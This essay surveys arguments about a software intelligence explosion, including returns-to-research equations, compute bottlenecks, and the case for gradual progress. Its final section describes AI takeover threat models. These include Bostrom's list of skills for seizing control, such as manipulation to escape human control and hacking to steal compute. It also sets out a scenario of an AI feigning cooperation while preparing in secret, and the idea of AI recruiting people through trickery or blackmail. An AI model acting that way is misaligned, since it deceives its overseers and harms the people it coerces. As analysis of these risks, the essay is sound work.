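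Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson therefore ask what would happen if AI took over AI research and nobody added hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they conclude that software alone would be "at least decently likely" to set off an intelligence explosion. In practice hardware would keep growing, which should raise the chances. Both later joined Chan's group, so the two papers' similar conclusions shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

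### How many researchers a developer could run

Chan and colleagues base their figure of at least millions of automated researchers on the amount of text that AI can produce. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research problems, models used an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the tokens per day by the tokens per researcher gives

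*10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷*

or about 20 million researchers. The true number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times larger or smaller, so the workforce could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, which comes to 48,000 tokens in eight hours. That would put OpenAI's workforce near the top of this range.

The assumption that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models could easily be wrong. The models in those tests were only attempting the problems, and doing them as well as an expert might take far more tokens. Forethought considers a case where an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million AIs would do the work of only a few thousand people. If the 20 million AIs each needed a thousand seconds, they would do the work of 20,000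 researchers, which is probably still more than the leading developers employ. If they needed ten thousand seconds, they would do the work of 2,000, which would add little.

The calculation also assumes that OpenAI uses all its capacity for running models on research and leaves none for its customers. It estimates the number of researchers, not the number of discoveries, and a million AIs that all had the same idea would make no more progress than one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which introduced this method, estimated 7 million workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do.

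Eth and Davidson reasonably reply that even if the first automated researchers were very expensive, better software would soon make them cheaper. Some parts of research will be harder to automate than others, so by the time AI matches experts at the hardest part, it should be far better than them at many of the others. And if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could spend all their time on the remaining 5%, which would then get twenty times as much human effort as before.

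In 2025, Forethought estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation would shorten this to a month or two. This initial speed-up would be a one-off gain from a sudden increase in the workforce. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat it separately from what happens next, when progress might keep accelerating or slow down again.

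### When progress keeps accelerating

After the initial jump, better software keeps enlarging the AI workforce, but further improvements get harder to find, so progress can slow even as the workforce grows. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary company whose one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software efficient enough to run two AIs on the same hardware. If doubling the workforce again takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the next doubling takes eighteen, the four AIs need four and a half months.

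Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling takes two months, the second takes one and a half, and the third takes a little over one. If this could go on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the extra workers offset the extra work and every doubling takes two months.

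Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often use to describe innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

*A* is software quality, the AI capability that a fixed amount of compute yields, and *dA/dt* is how fast it is rising. *E* is effective research labour, the amount of research that people and AIs are doing at the time. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The speed doubles if λ is 1 but rises by only about 62% if λ is 0.7, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

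The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. It is easier to see what it does after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of software quality, its rise as a proportion of its current level:

*(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ*

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

Full automation makes the workforce depend on the software. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Research labour is then proportional to software quality:

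*E = kA*

Here *k* is a constant, the amount of research labour for each unit of software quality. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

and dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate:

*(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)*

The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, the growth rate of software quality rises as the software gets better. When *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, and when *r* is exactly 1, it stays constant. In Forethought's example, *r* is about 0.6 for the company that slows down and 1.7 for the one that speeds up.

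Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. Calling this exponent *p* is less confusing, because it usually differs from the other quantity called *r* unless β is 1. Both are above 1 under exactly the same condition.

On this mathematics, Good was wrong to think an explosion was certain once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that if *r* is below 1, progress would still slow down after an initial jump even if AI did all AI research. They focus on *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in a finite time.

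An *r* of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence. Aschenbrenner called it bizarre to assume that the extra research effort would be just enough to keep progress constant. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI was unlikely to settle at a pace comfortable for humans. But people could deliberately keep the pace steady. Forethought compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. Governments might restrict AI research when it seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow.

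### Two worked examples

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. This gives an *r* of about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. Nine doublings then take

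*4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

after which progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. At ten times the speed, a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

For comparison, suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that *r* is 0.7. Then λ − β is −0.3, so each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about nine years.

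| | *r* ≈ 1.39 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| 7th doubling | 0.9 months | 15.7 months |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 months | 23.7 months |
| All nine | About 17 months | About 9 years |
| Growth rate afterwards | 11 times today's | About a sixth of today's |

In both cases software quality ends up at 512 times its starting level. Both values of *r* are well within the range that Forethought considers plausible with hardware held constant, roughly 0.5 to 2. A fairly ordinary uncertainty about *r* therefore makes the difference between a year and a half and most of a decade, and the gap widens quickly after that. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion to multiply effective compute by at least 100,000, which is between 16 and 17 doublings. That would take about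 19 months in the first example and about fifty years in the second.

The λ of 1.40 in the first example is odd, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. In the usual version of this equation, which Ord describes, λ can't be above 1. Perhaps hardware was growing at the same time as the workforce, and the estimates attributed the hardware's contribution to the researchers.

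A forecast needs both *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β, which determines how sharply. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged at 1.39, but the next doubling then takes about 87% as long as the last instead of 76%, and progress takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

Both examples also start at today's pace, so they leave out the initial jump from adding millions of researchers. If that jump shortened the first doubling to a month, as Forethought thinks possible, nine doublings would take just under four months in the first example and just under two years in the second. So even if *r* is below 1 and progress eventually slows, a large enough initial jump could bring a lot of progress in a short time.

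### More efficient or more intelligent?

The largest gap in this argument is that greater efficiency may not mean greater intelligence. A 512-fold rise in software quality might only let a developer run 512 times as many copies of the same AI. Ord points out that a model in which *A* measures efficiency describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may still give a lower limit on what would happen, because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency and would presumably choose whatever mixture worked best.

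Chan and colleagues try to cover intelligence with the same equation. If a developer can train models more efficiently, it can train a more capable model with the same compute. They assume that the gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, so that *E = kA* still holds, but they admit that this is questionable. The assumption could understate the effect of greater intelligence, because even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. It could also overstate the effect if each further gain in intelligence takes far more compute than the last.

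Forethought avoids the problem by defining a doubling of software to include any capability improvement that increases the AI's output of useful thought as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This simplifies the mathematics, but nobody knows how to measure the output of useful thought. Eth and Davidson give a reason to think that capability matters more than efficiency. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper and faster version of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was more capable, and developers are generally much more excited about improvements in capability. Most of AI's growing economic value has also come from new abilities, and much less from making old ones cheaper.

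If AI can do the research, the loop is therefore a good reason to expect a huge increase in research labour. This would lead to superintelligence only if that labour found ways to make AI much more intelligent, which seems to me uncertain but too plausible to dismiss.

 

Human researchers have been making AI more capable for years, so a much larger workforce should be able to continue. No one knows how far expert-level AI is from superintelligence. By Davidson and colleagues' conversion, a 512-fold improvement is slightly less than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If superintelligence is one such jump away, the first worked example reaches it in about a year and a half. If it is five jumps away, software improvements alone would reach their limit first.

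The model also treats capability as one thing. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI could become superhuman at making programs run faster, where it can easily check whether a change worked, and still be mediocre at running a company or treating patients, so a purely narrow acceleration wouldn't produce superintelligence. The acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to everything else.

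Even within AI research, the gains could be uneven. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI learns to do one of them with a thousandth of the compute. The total compute needed falls by only about half, because the other process needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI gets better at the remaining part.

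### What happens at infinity

Taken literally, the first worked example reaches infinite software quality after about 19 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this could happen. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems one after another, that hardware can run only so fast, and that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Economists have tested these equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year, which is a poor guide to growth of several hundred percent.

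An equation that fails at infinity can still be useful before that point. For example, exponential growth can describe an animal population for a long time before overcrowding slows it down, even though no population can grow exponentially forever. Ord argues that the accelerating curve might likewise fit AI progress for only a short time but cover a very large range of capabilities in that time.

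He also shows that whether software quality becomes infinite depends on the exact form of the equation. Raising *A* to a power is convenient, but other choices are possible. If the speed of progress were *A* × log(*A*), software quality would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite in a finite time. Starting from 10, it would pass 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. People living through this might not notice much difference from an infinite explosion.

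These equations all leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments, the data they need for training, and the months they wait for each new model. Most people who expect a more gradual rise begin their argument with these omissions.

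## The case for gradual progress

People can accept that AI will help to build better AI without expecting a sudden leap. Most who hold this view think AI will become extremely capable, but through a long series of improvements that everyone can see, because nearly all technology has developed that way so far.

### Many small gains

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson started from how innovation usually works. Most of the gain in a typical industry comes from a very large number of small improvements by different people in different places, rather than from a few famous inventions. A car maker in 1950 benefited from better steel, better tyres and cheaper electricity, and had invented almost none of them. Hanson thought an AI project would likewise depend on other firms for chips and tools, and that those firms would buy or copy much of what it discovered. He therefore expected the whole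 economy to improve together, with no single project far ahead.

To test the opposite view, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps them secret, and eventually takes over one industry after another. He doubted that sensible investors would believe such a plan, and he pointed out that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something like it. In the 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory developed the mouse and early forms of hypertext, and its staff were supposed to use their own tools to build better ones. The tools eventually spread around the world, but the laboratory did not get far ahead of everyone else.

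Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop did not improve its most important part, the brain doing the thinking. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a design, but a person still has to think of the design. AI that improved whatever does the thinking would be different. This reply answers the Engelbart example well, but it is weaker against the point about other firms. If five companies had AI of about the same quality, each could use its AI to build a better one, and progress could be very fast without any of them getting far ahead of the others.

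Hanson sees growth as gradual in the sense that many people share it, but his reading of history allows for it to be very fast. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years once they had industry. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 67-fold. Another change of that size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months.

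### Slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that weaker AI systems would change the world before very powerful ones arrive. If someone can build an AI that doubles the world's output in a year, then someone could probably have built a worse one somewhat earlier that raised output by 50%. That worse system would still be extremely valuable, so companies would build and sell it.

He turned this into a test. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

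History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over one period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them. However, figures for world output in 4000 BC are very rough, and both exceptions fall around the spread of farming, one of the few changes anyone would compare with the arrival of superintelligence.

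Some technologies also have thresholds. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier bombs, with no intermediate weapon in between. Christiano himself once estimated a roughly 30% chance that takeoff would fail his test.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop slowly without world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. AI might start out as such a small part of the economy that even very fast growth barely shows in the total until shortly before AI becomes transformative. A reader of the post answered with a calculation. Suppose AI can do anything people can do, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years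 before the start of that year, AI output was only 1/81, so the total was about 1. AI alone therefore nearly doubled output over those four years, and ordinary human growth makes up the rest.

AI narrowly passes the test here, and a fairly small difference in its growth rate would change the result. If AI output grew fourfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was half of human output. Total output would have risen by only about half over the previous four years, so AI would fail the test.

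The test also measures economic effects, which depend on how widely people use AI as well as on how intelligent it is. If a developer went from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months and told nobody, world output would hardly change. A law that kept AI out of most jobs could have a similar effect. Christiano's argument from profit is strong when companies release their systems quickly, but it applies less to a developer that prefers to use its best system for research.

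### When ideas get harder to find

The most familiar reason to expect slower progress is that researchers use up the easy ideas first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

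This is good evidence that research gets harder, but the same numbers can also support the opposing case. Density doubled about twenty times over the period. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each doubling took only about 15% more of them than the one before. If every doubling of chip density also doubled the number of AI researchers, the workforce would grow far faster than the difficulty, and progress would speed up. Forethought makes the same general argument about software. Human populations grow slowly regardless of progress in chips, so the past record doesn't show how diminishing returns would affect a workforce that grows with its own discoveries.

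The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans have not justified their assumptions about growth. Very few things keep growing at an accelerating rate for long, so he thinks anyone who expects intelligence to do so needs unusually good evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that some steps in improving AI will stay slow, that hardware has physical limits, and that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the resources put into it.

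One assumption he attacks is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose each AI can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After fifty rounds, intelligence is about 117 times its starting level. But if the gain halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Every machine in this second series designs a better one, as Good said it would, without producing an intelligence explosion.

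A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses chess to make a similar point. Chess programs need much more computing power for each further gain in their rating. If designing machines is like that, the speed of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

*dA/dt = log(A)*

Starting from 10, *A* would reach only about 41 after ten units of time. Its growth would keep speeding up, but so slightly that its graph would look almost straight.

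Ord answers the chess example well by pointing out that chess ratings are already logarithmic. In the Elo system, a player's rating rises by 400 points whenever their odds of winning become ten times better. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving at a constant rate when measured by its rating and exponentially when measured by its odds, and neither measure is obviously the right one. Likewise, Thorstad's claim that intelligence rises slowly compared with resources may be true only on some reasonable scales.

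Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable, and nobody has provided that evidence for growth across several orders of magnitude. The demand matters less for the more modest claim that two years of acceleration could be enough to reach superintelligence, even if the acceleration then stopped far short of unlimited intelligence. Thorstad separates the claim he attacks from weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he thinks deserve serious attention.

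### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose researchers on a ten-month AI project spend nine months on reading, coding and analysis, and one month waiting for a training run to finish. If AI does the nine months of work 100 times faster, that part takes about three days, but the training run still takes a month, so the whole project goes about nine times faster.

Computer scientists have a formula for this:

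*speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the work that goes faster (unrelated to Ord's exponent), and *s* is how many times faster that share goes. In the example, *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 100, so the overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise this only to 10. If *p* were 0.5, even infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed.

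Charles Jones, one of the economists who studied research productivity, calls the slow steps *weak links*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Economies have many of them. Computers now do arithmetic billions of times faster than clerks did, but output has not grown nearly as much, because most of what people want also requires things that computers don't do. As machines get better at some tasks, the others take up a larger share of time and money. Jones therefore expects that essential, hard-to-improve tasks will hold back growth, even when progress elsewhere is spectacular.

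However, the formula supports gradual progress less than gradualists might like. Research that runs nine times faster fits a year of progress into about six weeks. The formula also assumes that the slow tenth stays as it is. A sensible research team would look for ways to shorten the training run, and would focus on it if it took up nearly all of the remaining time.

How much a rise in machine intelligence can speed up AI research depends on whether the inputs to research are *substitutes* or *complements*. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements if neither is much use alone, like cars and drivers. AI research needs both thought and compute, because someone with a promising idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Millions of automated researchers would supply an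 enormous amount of thought but no extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula with a number, σ (sigma), for how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. The difference is easiest to see with numbers. If thought and compute start out equally important, and compute stays fixed, this is how much total research effort rises:

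| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 (in between) | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |

The first column uses the same bottleneck formula, with *p* set to one half. If that column is right, a million times as many researchers would achieve at most twice as much. As Whitfill and Wu point out, software alone could then cause an explosion only if improvements became easier to find as the software got better. If they did become easier to find, human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI.

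Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If they could predict how a large model will behave from a test a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size test. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and tests close to full size need more compute as developers build larger models. Better algorithms don't obviously solve this. They reduce the compute needed for each experiment, but developers also use them to train more capable models, which increases the compute needed for the experiments that matter.

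Whitfill and Wu fitted their model to data from four AI companies and found that compute and labour were strong substitutes in one version but almost perfect complements in another. Such conflicting results make forecasting difficult, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to the lack of strong empirical evidence.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

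The equations for AI that improves AI treat progress as continuous. In practice, a developer finishes one model, uses it to work on the next, and gets the benefit only when the next one is ready. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasizes the *generation time*, Ord's term for how long one AI generation takes to produce the next and hand over to it.

He compares it to the howl that comes from holding a microphone near a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are too short for people to notice. With AI a step can last for months, and this changes the mathematics.

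If the time between generations never falls below some minimum, AI can't become infinitely capable by any particular date, because only a limited number of generations can arrive before then and each adds a finite amount of capability. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months, and the first four are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as capable as their immediate predecessors. After a year, capability has risen 32,768-fold. If the pattern continues, after two years it has risen by a factor of more than 10⁷⁶, which is absurdly large but still finite.

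Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an example in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers run on computer chips and also work on making chips faster. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the first four years. But if the generation times were 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, progress would never reach infinity, because the sum of those times grows without limit.

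Ord was surprised by how little the size of each improvement matters. Adding the same small amount each generation is enough to reach infinity in a finite time if the generation time falls fast enough, but no amount of improvement per generation is enough if it doesn't.

Continuous growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Under Ord's equation *dA/dt = A × log(A)*, for example, the number of digits in *A* grows exponentially. The equation could hold if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of that number. Ord regarded this as a narrow special case when he considered only continuous growth. Once he allowed for generation times, he expected growth to be faster than exponential but never infinite by default.

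He thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI might rewrite the ordinary code around a model in seconds, but such improvements probably run out quickly unless the model changes too. Better training takes months, and a new method for making chips can take decades. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) adds that intelligence can improve the choice of what to test without shortening the test.

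Ord suggests that progress might therefore go through phases. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles at a steady exponential rate. Growth then slows when AI approaches some limit on its abilities. If each generation is 50% more capable than the last, and the generation time falls from six months to one month, capability would grow 2.25-fold a year at first and about 130-fold a year later.

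This gives some support to people who expect gradual progress, since it removes the most extreme version of the argument they oppose. But a steady 130-fold increase every year is about as alarming as an explosion. Ord's result also makes it hard for either side to prove its case with a graph. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without capability ever becoming infinite.

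### Naam's ten steps

Most of these arguments would apply to almost any technology. The writer and futurist Ramez Naam tried to make the case from recent figures on AI itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep itself going. His argument has ten steps:

1. AI is already superintelligent in some narrow areas.
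2. Real AI research is harder than the tests suggest. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their results on coding tests had led people to expect.
3. Impressive rises in AI activity produce much smaller gains in useful work.
4. There is no sign of runaway acceleration.
5. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, because longer training and longer thinking both bring steeply diminishing returns.
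6. Developers may need better AI just to maintain the pace, as Anthropic has reported.
7. Progress gets harder because ideas get harder to find.
8. The loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.
9. OpenAI's own data also point to a weak loop.
10. Breakthroughs could still speed things up, and better data are badly needed.

The third step has the most striking figure. Naam reports in a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held steadily, doubling the use of AI would increase the number of experiments by about 7%. This comparison may slightly understate AI's contribution, since AI could also make each experiment better. And if OpenAI had little spare compute, the number of experiments could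 not have risen much however good the AI was. The small rise would then be evidence of a bottleneck, which also supports Naam's case, but weaker evidence about the quality of AI's work.

The sixth step can also be used to argue against gradual progress. If AI keeps progress at its present pace while ideas get harder to find, it must already be doing a great deal of valuable research. It isn't obvious that its effect on progress would remain modest once it did all the research.

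Later evidence has weakened the fourth step most. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on Anthropic that the company had commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's test scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is coming, agree that progress has accelerated. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they emphasise that each further unit of progress has required more resources than the last.

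An acceleration is still compatible with Naam's main conclusion, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to double it again. His conclusion depends on his estimate in the eighth step, which he calls tentative. That estimate describes the loop as it was in 2026, when people still did an important part of the research, whereas the usual argument for an explosion is about what happens after people no longer do that part.

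In his second essay, Naam addresses that argument more directly by asking what millions of AIs could do together. In the experiments he reviews, using more AIs often produced an answer sooner but did much less to help solve harder problems, and the benefit sometimes seemed to stop altogether. This is a serious problem for forecasts that treat a million AIs as a million researchers. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a possible counterexample, because many people credit it to a very large group of AIs. But one success doesn't show how much the size of the group contributed, and Naam admits he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like.

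The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also uses mathematics in a reply that Smith quotes. Patel notes that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. He thinks it improved so quickly because computers can check mathematical answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, and that much of AI research is similar. For example, a computer can check whether a change makes a program run faster. If he is right, measurements from before the jump would be a poor guide to what comes after it, just as AI's arithmetic in 2023 was a poor guide to its later ability. His comparison is weaker for research that depends on long and expensive training runs, which allow far fewer rounds of practice. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he also says that AI models still lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive at work. He still expects superintelligence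 by 2030.

### How gradual is gradual?

People who argue for gradual progress rarely mean that it will be slow by ordinary standards. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff could count as slow even if world output doubled in four years, then in two, and then in one, making the economy eight times its original size after seven years. Governments would have more warning than in a takeoff of a few weeks, but many countries need more than seven years to plan and build a railway line.

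Naam expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. *Lossy self-improvement*, which rejects a fast takeoff, still allows for a year or more of rapid progress as AI takes on more of the research. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essays on his blog, is unsure who is right about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike even without one.

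Ord makes the same concession in mathematical terms. If AI made research ten times faster but never sped it up any further, there would be no explosion or self-sustaining acceleration. A graph of progress would have the same shape as before, but each year would still bring as many advances as a decade did previously.

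## The case that superior intelligence brings power

Ten years of AI progress in one year would matter far less if the resulting systems could think brilliantly but do very little. People who expect the systems to be powerful usually cite humans as their first example, because humans came to dominate other animals without being stronger or having better natural weapons.

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines life on Earth five million years ago. The ancestors of lions had claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. The ancestors of humans had fingers too weak to break a tree. They would need steel to cut stone, and their bodies could not get nearly hot enough to melt metal. The idea of them one day altering DNA would have looked ridiculous, since fingers are far too big to handle it. Yudkowsky thinks people make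 the same mistake today when they assume that an AI can't do anything interesting over the internet until somebody builds it a body.

He gives similar answers to other common doubts. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that guns came from intelligence. They ask where an AI would get money, and he notes that humans started without any and invented it. They say that success also takes charisma, and he answers that charisma comes from the brain too. This last answer works if intelligence includes skill with people, but that definition can become too broad. If intelligence meant the ability to get whatever one wants, it would bring power by definition, and Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived, as Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

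The human example proves that a mental advantage can grow into enormous physical power, but not that every mental advantage will. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, observed that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but little control over what mice do.

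If human power came mostly from culture, the example is weaker still. A forum post, *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, argues that an AI could be much more intelligent than people and still have no comparable advantage over them, because people already have language, which lets them build up knowledge. The host of the reading group concluded instead that machines that share knowledge even better than people do should also become powerful, even if none of them is a genius.

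The human example is a poor guide to how quickly intelligence brings power. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours and had already spread across far more of the planet than chimpanzees ever did, but they had no farms or engines. An AI could skip most of the development that followed because it would start with libraries, factories and billions of people to trade with. How quickly it could use them depends on what it can do from a computer.

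### Skills that could bring power

Bostrom listed six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. He called them superpowers:

| Skill | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Gaining the other skills |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
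| Hacking | Stealing money and computing hardware |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Earning money | Paying for everything else |

An AI wouldn't need to start with all six abilities. One that was excellent at AI research, for example, might give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has most of these abilities. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly only when it expects to win.

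Bostrom counts an AI's ability as a superpower only if it is well above the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could hack better than any person wouldn't qualify if the world's security engineers, working together and with AI of their own, could keep it out. An AI with several such superpowers would obviously be very powerful, but it is doubtful whether being more intelligent than any person would make an AI more capable than everyone else put together.

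### From software to the physical world

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with internet access could do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do. They compare it to a prisoner, who may be brilliant and still have little power, but they note that some crime bosses have run their empires from prison.

An AI could earn money by writing software or trading shares, perhaps within minutes, but buying physical things with it would take longer. A factory that pays for a large machine today may wait a year for it. People can also refuse to trade with the AI. One member of the reading group worried that an AI might trade well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Another answered that the world would close its stock markets, or make traders appear in person and sign on paper, before it let one trader become that dominant.

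An AI could get people to help it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or sometimes just by asking. When OpenAI turned off its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although it had only flattered them and had no plan to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a language model that accidentally brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. People would slow the process down, because they take time to read, travel and decide whom to trust. Most would also need more persuading to commit a serious crime than to attend a parade. But an AI could approach a great many people at once, and it might need only a few of them to help.

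An AI that can send messages, order materials and give people instructions could manage a company. It might make decisions in seconds, but hiring staff, getting permits and putting up buildings would take months or years. Taking over an existing firm would be much quicker, because it would already have staff and buildings. Owners might choose to hand over management if the AI made them more money.

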